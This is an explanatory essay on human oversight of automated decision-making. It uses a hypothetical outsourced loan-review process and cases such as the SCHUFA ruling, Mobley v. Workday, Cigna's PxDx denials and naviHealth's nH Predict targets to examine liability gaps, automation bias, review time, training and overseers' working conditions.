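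The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk. They also rated their own responsibility, so the experiment does not show how a judge or a victim's family would divide the blame. It also left out the company using the drone and the overseer's employer, the parties that matter most when a company outsources oversight. Even so, the results suggest that if the bank's software let reviewers do little except accept a score, its records would show 12,000 human approvals a day from people who did not feel they had decided anything.

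### When one firm scores and another decides

Responsibility can also disappear when one company assesses a person and another acts on the assessment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

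The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but denied having decided anything, so OQ had nobody who could explain the refusal.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this division in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would create a gap in legal protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would lack the information to do so.

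Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies, even if the person being scored does not object. The agency must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the CJEU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

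The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the SCHUFA ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. But whether Article 22 covers a particular provider depends on what its clients do with the scores. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how heavily lenders used them. An agency could sell the same score to two banks and be making a decision for only one of them, and it may not know which one.

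The bank that hired the contractor runs purchased software on its own applicants' data, so it is the controller and cannot blame an outside agency. If it bought finished scores instead, the agency would also have duties to the applicants. Hiring people to review the scores would not automatically remove the agency's duties, because the bank would still be drawing strongly on the scores if the reviewers accepted almost every low one.

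### Suing the vendor in Mobley v. Workday

A US court is considering a similar question about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's applicant-screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

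US discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday and so made it their agent. His surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

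Lin reasoned that, as alleged, the software took part in the employers' decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than simply applying their criteria "in a rote way." A company that supplied only a database would be in a different position.

The difficulty with this theory is that an agent normally acts under the control of the party it represents, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if employers seldom use it. Employers can switch off a feature, override a recommendation or end the contract. This reasoning could also cover a contractor whose staff reject job applicants for an employer, because Lin found that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating work to software and to a person.

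No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, so that other applicants could join. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. By June the judge had refused to dismiss the claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

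More than 15,000 people have joined the AI hiring lawsuit against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that employers made all the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so this comparison doesn't rule out that the features made rejection more likely for older people. To find out, the court would need applicants' ages, and Workday says the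 evidence obtained so far does not include them.

Even if Mobley wins, employers will still have their own duties. The agency theory lets applicants sue the vendor as well as the employer, which helps them most when the vendor's software had the same effect at hundreds of employers.

### When every party meets its target

A wrong decision can also get through when nobody is careless or evasive. A nurse who earns €3,200 a month applies to the bank for a loan, but the scoring system reads her income as €2,300 and gives her a low score. The provider had told the bank that about 2 percent of scores would be wrong. The bank accepted that rate because it had hired reviewers. Its contract requires them to catch 75 percent of the errors, and in tests they do. The reviewer spent five minutes on the nurse's file, but the scan of her payslip was blurred and €2,300 looked right.

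The provider can show that its system performed as described, and the contractor can show that it met its target. But a 2 percent error rate on 12,000 scores a day produces 240 errors, and reviewers who catch 75 percent of them miss 60. That makes nearly 22,000 wrong scores a year, some of which lead to refusals. If the provider reports only its error rate and the contractor only its detection rate, neither report will contain that figure, so someone at the bank has to calculate it from both.

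Suppose the bank has done so and decided that 60 missed errors a day is acceptable. That choice is defensible for the system as a whole, but the nurse still has no loan and nobody is looking for her file. All three companies will count the day as a success unless she complains.

### What the applicant can claim

The nurse's strongest rights are against the bank, as the table shows.

| Party | What she can ask for | Main obstacle |
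|---|---|---|
| Bank | Access to her data and correction of her income under the GDPR; human review if the decision falls under Article 22; compensation under Article 82 if the bank broke the GDPR | She must prove a breach, a loss and a link between them, and she has no general right to a loan |
| Contractor | Compensation under Article 82 if it broke its own duties as a processor or disobeyed the bank's lawful instructions | It followed its instructions, and she may not know it exists |
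| Provider | Possibly damages for negligence under national law | She has no contract with it, and many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss |

New EU consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, improve her position against the bank. If a lender's credit check involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation and a human review. This right applies even if the decision was not solely automated, so the bank could not avoid it by pointing to its human reviewers. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 86 will also entitle her to an explanation from the bank, but the Act creates no right to compensation.

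Compensation is harder to get than a second look. If the nurse borrows €10,000 for five years from another lender at 9 percent instead of 6 percent, she pays about €855 more in interest, and a lawyer could easily cost more than that. If 10,000 applicants each lost that much, the total would exceed €8.5 million, enough to justify a collective claim. But each applicant would first have to discover that the bank had misread a payslip, and the contractor's indemnity to the bank would not help them discover it.

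### What product liability covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

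The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A child injured by a defective driverless car could therefore claim, but the nurse could not. Mobley's complaint would fall outside it too, even if he lived in the EU. The contractor's reviews are probably outside it as well, because they are a service that people provide, not a product.

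Where the directive does apply, it addresses the moral crumple zone. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party's mistake also contributed. If a defective driverless car hit someone partly because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, the manufacturer would still owe the victim full compensation, though it could then try to recover some of it from the assistant's employer.

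People with financial losses have no equivalent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Three legal forms of oversight

The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein thinks that oversight rules help organisations decide where liability falls, so the gaps described so far may not be accidents. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (ADM is automated decision-making), he notes that lawmakers keep requiring human oversight even though studies keep finding that it does not improve how systems perform. He thinks researchers have missed its practical uses because they treat all oversight as the same thing.

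He distinguishes between laws that require a human as a "final decision-maker", as a "system operator" or as a "supply chain input". In each role, the overseer has a different relationship with the organisation that controls the automation. A bank employee who signs every refusal would count as a final decision-maker, and Uber's safety driver would count as a system operator. The contractor's reviewers look most like a supply chain input, because the bank buys their work from another company, just as it buys its software.

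Each of these arrangements would give the bank a different defence. If an employee signs each refusal, the bank can argue that a person made the decision and that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. If an operator is supposed to stop the system, the bank can blame a failure on that person. If it buys reviews from a contractor, it can treat a bad review as a breach of contract. Goldenfein claims that oversight rules work as a "managerial instrument" that organisations use to balance compliance and efficiency against the distribution of liability.

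The claim is plausible, but a company's motives are hard to establish from its structure. A bank that hires reviewers to catch errors and one that hires them to take the blame could have similar organisation charts. Their spending and the authority they give reviewers would be better evidence, because a bank that only wanted someone to blame would have little reason to pay for planted-error tests or let reviewers' overrides take effect at once.

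### Does clear allocation close the gap?

An opposing view is that organisations can prevent these gaps by settling in advance who answers for what. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* develops a version of this view in which whoever sets an AI agent's rules must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. The paper also distinguishes between failures in specifying the rules, in translating them for the agent, in the agent's compliance with them, and in the later inspection of its work. Responsibility lies in a different place for each type of failure.

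The Uber crash shows that dividing tasks clearly is not enough. The driver's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and that clarity made it easier to blame her alone. The paper's rule would work better here because it would also require Uber to answer for removing the second operator. It matters most that the party that has to answer is the one that could have changed the system.

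The nurse's case is harder than the paper's main example, in which one person gives instructions to an AI secretary, because the provider, the bank and the contractor all had opportunities to take precautions. Even if each truthfully explained its part to her, she would still be €855 worse off. Moral answerability also doesn't create a legal right to compensation. If the parties divide responsibility by contract, the one with the most bargaining power can assign it to somebody else.

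Article 82 of the GDPR has a better rule for cases with several companies. If more than one controller or processor is responsible for the damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The nurse would not have to work out each company's share. But the rule covers only companies that broke the GDPR, so it may not help her if all three complied.

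Lawmakers could go further and make the bank compensate every applicant it refuses because of a factual error, whoever made the error. If 30 of the 60 missed errors a day led to such refusals and each cost the applicant €855, the bank would owe about €25,650 a day. That is more than the €24,000 a day it pays for the reviews, so it would have a strong reason to improve them. But it might also stop offering small loans on which it earns little. Lawmakers would also have to define a factual error. A misread payslip is easy to classify, but a forecast that a self-employed applicant's income will fall is difficult.

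## Time, training and authority: what employers must give overseers

A bank that had to compensate every applicant it wrongly refused would want its reviewers to catch more errors, and how many they catch depends partly on their working conditions. The AI Act will require deployers to choose competent overseers and support them, but it does not list what that support includes. The bank's reviewers need enough time for each file, training on the system's mistakes, information they can check, authority to disagree, and feedback on past decisions. Because the reviewers work for a contractor, no single company can supply all of this.

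### The arithmetic of review time

Reviewing 12,000 files a day at three minutes each takes 600 hours. Reviewers need time for breaks, training and handovers, so an eight-hour shift might leave six hours for reviewing. The bank would then need 100 reviewers. If it had only 20, they could spend just 36 seconds on each file.

| Reviewers | Time per file if they review all 12,000 | Files they can review at three minutes each |
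|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 minutes | 12,000 |
| 50 | 90 seconds | 6,000 |
| 20 | 36 seconds | 2,400 |

Breaks also affect the workload limit in the contract. A limit of 96 files per shift allows five minutes per file only if reviewers work for eight hours without stopping. With six productive hours, it allows three minutes and 45 seconds. To average five minutes per file, the bank would need a limit of 72 files and about 167 reviewers.

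How long a review should take depends on the task. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in its TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. A loan reviewer can likewise compare an income figure with a payslip in seconds, but needs longer to decide whether a freelancer's earnings are stable.

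Researchers disagree about how strongly time pressure makes people rely on a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, concludes from earlier research that the effect may depend on the task. The bank could test this on its own task by giving some reviewers three minutes per file and others five, and planting the same errors in both queues. If both groups caught equally few errors, the bank would have to look for a cause other than time.

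The contractor decides how many reviewers work each shift, but the bank sets the number of files and the pay. If the bank pays for only 36 seconds of review per file, the contractor can't give reviewers three minutes for each one.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how the US health insurer Cigna refused to pay for certain tests and treatments. Cigna's software checked the codes for each procedure and the patient's diagnosis against the company's list. If they did not match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

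At 1.2 seconds each, the doctors' reviews of about 300,000 claims took roughly 100 hours. Three-minute reviews would have taken 15,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, and the doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled. At the same speed, one person could get through the bank's 12,000 files in four hours.

Cigna replied that the article contained factual errors. It said the process, called PxDx, matched codes without AI and covered about 50 low-cost procedures. It also said that PxDx automatically paid 94 percent of the claims it checked and that patients had already received their treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code,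 the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Even if PxDx is not AI, the case shows what can happen to human review when software has already suggested the answer. A doctor adds almost nothing by repeating the software's check of whether a code is on a list, and a second or two is too short for decisions that require medical judgement. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and found that it had been medically necessary.

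A federal judge has dismissed one of the patients' claims but let some patients pursue two others, for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. By August 2026, the two sides had exchanged most of their documents, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

### Reviewing fewer files for longer

Instead of giving every file 36 seconds, a bank with 20 reviewers could choose 2,400 files a day and give each one three minutes. If 2 percent of all scores are wrong, a random selection of that size would contain 48 of the day's 240 errors. Reviewers who caught 65 percent of those would correct 31. Reviewing a random sample is therefore useful for measuring the error rate but prevents few errors.

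The bank would do better to have reviewers check the system's lowest-confidence scores. If the 2,400 files with those scores contained 60 percent of the errors, the same reviewers would correct about 94 errors. To match that by skimming every file for 36 seconds, they would have to catch 39 percent of all errors.

Reviewing only doubtful scores would miss the mistakes that the system makes with high confidence, as happens with driverless cars that request help only when their confidence is low. The bank could therefore use 2,000 of its daily reviews for doubtful scores and 400 for a random selection of the rest. Those 400 might contain only four or five errors a day, but over a month they could reveal a pattern.

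The bank could instead review only refusals, much as Cigna's doctors saw only the claims that failed the code check. If the bank refuses half of its applicants, 50 reviewers could spend three minutes on each refusal. This would protect people from being wrongly refused a loan, but nobody would notice when the system approved a loan the borrower could not afford.

Checking a sample does not protect people whose cases fall outside it, so TechDispatch recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample represents different groups. The bank has to design the sample itself, because a contractor could choose easy files.

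### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for software vulnerabilities, summarises two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a reviewer accepts a low score based on a misread payslip. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag, such as a forged payslip.

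One of the clearest experiments involved 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues gave them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
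|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't transfer directly to ordinary work, because the AI system was simulated and 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. The bank's system is wrong far less often, which could make its reviewers less alert. TechDispatch describes it as well documented that people become less vigilant when they monitor systems that rarely fail.

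In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. This fits the suggestion by Sterz and colleagues that paperwork discourages overrides. The bank could even out the effort by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or override a score.

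Other studies have found weaker effects or none. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about subjects they neither knew nor had a stake in. The survey suggests that these participants had little reason to check the AI system's recommendations properly and wanted to finish as many tasks as possible.

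The mammogram experiment shows that experts can still be badly misled in their own field. But a contractor that hires people with no credit experience and pays them per file would recreate the conditions in which researchers have found the most automation bias.

### Training on the system's mistakes

TechDispatch recommends teaching overseers how the system works, what it cannot do, how to intervene and which kind of error matters most. Training should also include real examples of the system's failures. TechDispatch cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats practice on cases known to be wrong as part of an overseer's competence.

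The bank, for example, could train overseers on 100 old files, 30 of them with wrong scores. Trainees would see files in which the system misread a payslip, confused two people with the same name, or counted a debt twice. They would also have to leave the 70 correct scores unchanged. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, supports this mix of right and wrong outputs, which the bank's planted-error tests already use.

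General experience may also help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found much less automation bias among those further along in their medical training. The sample was small, but the result supports hiring people who already know credit, since a short course about automation bias can't replace years of training. That costs more than hiring beginners and warning them about the bias.

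The training depends on all three companies. The software company knows the system's technical limits, the bank has the complaints and corrected files, and the contractor runs the classes. When the software company updates its system, the contractor has to update the training examples, because the new version may make different mistakes.

The AI Act's literacy duty sets a low minimum for this training. The amended Article 4, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires providers and deployers to take account of people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the system, and the people it affects. But organisations do not have to guarantee any individual a particular level of AI literacy. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the board of member states' representatives must adopt recommendations.

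A general online course might therefore satisfy Article 4, but if reviewers still could not recognise a misread payslip after taking it, the employer would not have met its separate duty to assign competent overseers. The bank's entrance test would be better evidence of that ability than an attendance record.

### Information that reviewers can check

Many designers try to help overseers by having the system explain its output, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Teams of people and AI were no more accurate with explanations than with only the system's answer and its confidence.

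Explanations can do harm by making a wrong answer look as though somebody has already checked it. TechDispatch describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation.

However, other research in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI system's answer is easier than doing the task alone. This could explain some of the disagreement. A reviewer can spot the mistake at once if the bank's screen shows "monthly income: €2,300" beside the payslip. But if the screen shows that applicants with a similar profile often default, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with and may believe it.

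Changing what reviewers see first can also help. Experiments have found that people rely less on an AI system if they make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Doing this at the bank would take 6,000 hours of work a day. In a quicker version, reviewers would type in the income from the payslip before the screen shows what the system read. If this added 20 seconds per file, it would take about 67 hours a day, or 11 more reviewers. Nobody has tested this version at the bank, so it should start with a trial.

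The software company has to provide these features. TechDispatch notes that, for high-stakes decisions, many scholars prefer models that people can understand without a separate explanation. A bank considering a less transparent model for a small gain in accuracy should weigh that gain against the extra difficulty for its reviewers.

### Authority to disagree

Advisers in Poland's public employment service had formal authority to override an algorithm but little chance to do so. From 2014 to 2019, the algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. According to TechDispatch, advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

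Reviewers therefore need an override button, written criteria for using it, and managers who accept the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the system must not harm a reviewer's career when an employer measures how many cases people process. The bank can set up the button and write the criteria, but the contractor's managers set the daily targets and decide on promotions.

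A high rate of agreement with the system does not prove that reviewers lack authority. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The officers may have trusted the system too much, or its recommendations may have been good. At the bank, where 98 percent of scores are right, perfect reviewers would agree with 98 percent of them, so the bank has to look at what reviewers do with the other 2 percent.

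Reviewers also need to know what to use their authority for. TechDispatch summarises experiments on hiring and lending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

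Outside reviewers have to guess what the bank wants, and may assume it wants fewer risky loans. The bank should state in its criteria that correcting an unfair refusal is as much part of the job as stopping a bad loan. A written statement may not be enough, since the professionals in the experiment also acted on interests that nobody had spelled out. Reviewers will probably notice if the bank praises the contractor only when defaults fall.

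### Feedback on past decisions

A reviewer who never learns which decisions were wrong will keep making the same mistakes. Airports address this with threat image projection, in which software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. TechDispatch recommends similar techniques for people who oversee automated decisions, both to teach them and to keep them alert.

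The bank could use some of its planted errors to teach reviewers, with immediate feedback. But that feedback would show reviewers what the planted files look like, and they might start to recognise them. The bank should therefore use a separate set of files to measure the contractor's performance, and give results on those only after the test has ended.

Real decisions give slower and less complete feedback. The bank may learn after two years that a borrower has defaulted, but it never finds out whether a person it refused would have repaid. If reviewers heard only about defaults, they would learn to worry about wrongly approving loans but not about wrongly refusing them. To correct this, the bank could send them the results of its random checks on refused applications.

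Complaints alone cannot fill this gap. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. If the bank's wrongly refused applicants complained at the same rate, reviewers would hear about only one in twenty of these mistakes.

Nearly all of this information reaches the bank first. The contractor can organise a weekly discussion of difficult files, but it depends on the bank for repayment records, complaints and second opinions. The contractor also has to give reviewers paid time to read the feedback, which reduces the number of files they can handle.

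### Who has to prevent automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty does not match the causes of the bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but psychological research also points to tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which depend on the overseer's workplace.

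Outsourcing makes the mismatch worse because it puts some of these causes outside the deployer's direct control too. The table applies their argument to the bank.

| Cause of automation bias | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Design of the screen | Software company |
| Warnings in the instructions | Software company, if the bank and the contractor pass them on |
| Workload | Bank, through the number of files and the price; contractor, through staffing |
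| Tiredness | Contractor, through shifts and breaks |
| Training | Contractor, with examples from the bank and the software company |
| Accountability for results | Contractor's managers, and the bank through its tests |

Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as a requirement to include a warning. A warning is easy to add, but a reviewer who has read it still has 36 seconds per file. They argue that Article 14 demands measures that make automation bias less likely, because it requires effective oversight. They also think deployers plausibly share the duty for the causes of bias they control, if their obligation to assign competent and supported overseers is read together with Article 14. This is an interpretation, and the provisions on deployers don't mention automation bias.

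The duty would be difficult to enforce because it is rarely possible to prove that automation bias caused a single wrong decision. The reviewer who accepted the wrong figure for the nurse's income had spent five minutes on a blurred scan, and might have misread the income even without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions, including the times recorded for each decision.

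They would like the AI Act's technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would be the most reliable method, but they doubt lawmakers would require anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

A bank that already plants errors could run a small test of how much a wrong score misleads reviewers. It would give the same 200 files to two similar groups of reviewers, one shown the wrong score and the other shown no score. If the first group decided 65 percent of the files correctly and the second 80 percent, the 15-point difference would be an estimate of the harm done by showing the wrong score, and it would exceed the margin of error of about nine points. The bank would learn more from such a result than from a signed statement that every reviewer is aware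 of automation bias.

### Can support make people good at oversight?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them. He argued that these policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of fixing the algorithm. TechDispatch repeated the warning in 2025 and cited Green in support of reviewing and approving systems publicly before anyone uses them.

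The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of the difficulty in 1983. Organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working well. She called this "an impossible task". More time and better training would not solve this problem if the overseer had no independent way of knowing the right answer.

Laux's proposed response, which he calls institutionalised distrust, is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased, careless or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify using the system at all, involve several people in decisions, rotate supervisors and publish tests of how well the oversight works. People affected by a decision could challenge it in court. Laux accepts that this would not make AI systems free of risk. TechDispatch adds that the approach may fail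 in an organisation whose own norms are biased, and the experiment with 1,400 professionals suggests that this is a realistic worry.

Green's objection is strongest for forecasts. The bank's system may have learned from hundreds of thousands of past loans, and a reviewer with three minutes has little basis for overruling its estimate that an applicant will default. The objection is weaker for factual errors, because a reviewer who looks at the payslip has better evidence than a system that misread it. The bank can reasonably expect good support to help reviewers catch factual errors, but it should not present reviewers as a safeguard against wrong forecasts.

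Even for factual errors, the bank should have to show that its reviewers catch enough of them before it uses their review to justify using the system. It should also compare the cost of supporting reviewers with the cost of a better system. Reducing the error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent would prevent 120 wrong scores a day. To prevent as many without improving the system, reviewers would have to correct half of its errors, a higher rate than even the most experienced radiologists achieved when the suggestion they saw was wrong.

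## Protecting overseers from retaliation and psychological harm

A reviewer with enough time and training to spot a misread payslip may still leave the wrong score in place if they could lose their job for correcting it. Other overseers do their work well but become ill from it. Checking a filter for violent content, for example, requires looking at the violence. Many of these overseers work for contractors, while the client sets the targets or designs the tools that put them at risk.

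### A target of 1 percent

NaviHealth manages nursing-home and rehabilitation stays for patients in private Medicare plans. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought the company in 2020 for about $2.5 billion. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, an article from the trade publisher Becker's. The company also works for other insurers as an outside contractor.

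Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and forecasts how long the patient will stay. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the case. The coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a company doctor, who can refuse payment.

In November 2023 Ross and Herman reported in the medical news outlet STAT that naviHealth had set targets for how closely patients' stays should match its forecasts. Internal documents showed a limit of 3 percent over the forecast in 2022 and less than 1 percent in 2023. The limit applied to the combined stays of each coordinator's patients, so if the forecasts for ten patients added up to 100 days, the 2023 target required their stays to total less than 101 days.

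One coordinator had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in a busy week. If each of the 27 had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and 1 percent of that is less than five days. Giving one patient with pneumonia another week would miss the target unless another patient left early.

Former coordinators told STAT that missing the target could get them disciplined or fired, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. STAT spoke to only three former employees for the story, but the target also appears in the company's documents.

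Supervisors also watched how often each coordinator's patients appealed. Lynch said her supervisor told her, "Your appeals are high." NaviHealth replied that it asked patients about their appeals to understand unresolved problems and improve its service. A coordinator whose record suffers with each appeal still has a reason to discourage appeals, and a successful appeal is one of the few ways a company can learn that it was wrong.

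### Why the target defeats oversight

An overseer prevents harm by disagreeing with the system when it is wrong. Under NaviHealth's target, each extra day of a patient's stay counted against the coordinator, even if the patient needed it. Coordinators could still approve longer stays, so a clinician nominally oversaw every case, but each approval made their results worse. Sterz and colleagues would call this a failure of fitting intentions, because coordinators could help patients but had a personal reason not to.

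Pooling patients lets the target allow for individual differences when groups are very large, because patients who recover quickly make up for those who recover slowly. If the forecasts are right on average, and the time patients need varies around 17 days with a standard deviation of 8 days, the average for a group of *n* patients has a standard deviation of 8 ÷ √*n* days. The target allows an excess of only 0.17 days.

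| Patients in the group | Standard deviation of their average stay | Chance of missing the target if every decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (one coordinator's caseload) | 1.5 days | 46% |
| 400 (perhaps a year's work) | 0.4 days | 34% |
| 100,000 (a whole company) | 0.025 days | Almost none |

The target could thus be a reasonable check on the forecasts for a whole company, but for one coordinator it mostly measures luck and a willingness to hold patients to the forecast. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 percent figure came from company-wide data and managers did not judge anyone on it alone. However, STAT found the target in a document listing an individual coordinator's goals.

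Even the company-wide version depends on the forecasts being right on average. NaviHealth could not cite a peer-reviewed study comparing the forecasts with patients' actual outcomes. A safer measure would compare coordinators' decisions with those of independent clinicians. The bank should judge its reviewers by how many planted errors they catch, and never by how often they agree with the scoring system.

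### UnitedHealth's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group told a federal court in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only doctors refuse payment, after reviewing each patient's case and without relying on the forecasting tool nH Predict. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it. They use the forecasts to plan for a patient's return home and to help set review dates. The company also offered documents to show that its doctors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

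Even if all of this is true, the target could still do harm. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it without involving a doctor, but one who is worried about the target can refer the patient to a doctor instead. The doctor may never look at the forecast, but the forecast has still influenced which cases arrive and when.

The doctors also depend on what coordinators write. UnitedHealth's filing lists about 2,000 coordinators and 122 doctors, or about 16 coordinators per doctor. Ross and Herman report that in 2021 coordinators complained that a doctor kept overruling their advice to extend care, and that a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading" everything they wrote. A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaints and trained its doctors to read all the documents.

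Patients and their families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims but let them pursue two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurer had said in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court can ask whether software made them instead.

The most useful evidence about the targets may not have emerged yet. A magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators from November 2017 onward (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company had argued that these were irrelevant because coordinators do not deny care. The order also cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH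 Predict in 2019. That figure does not isolate the effect of the targets, because UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the software at the same time.

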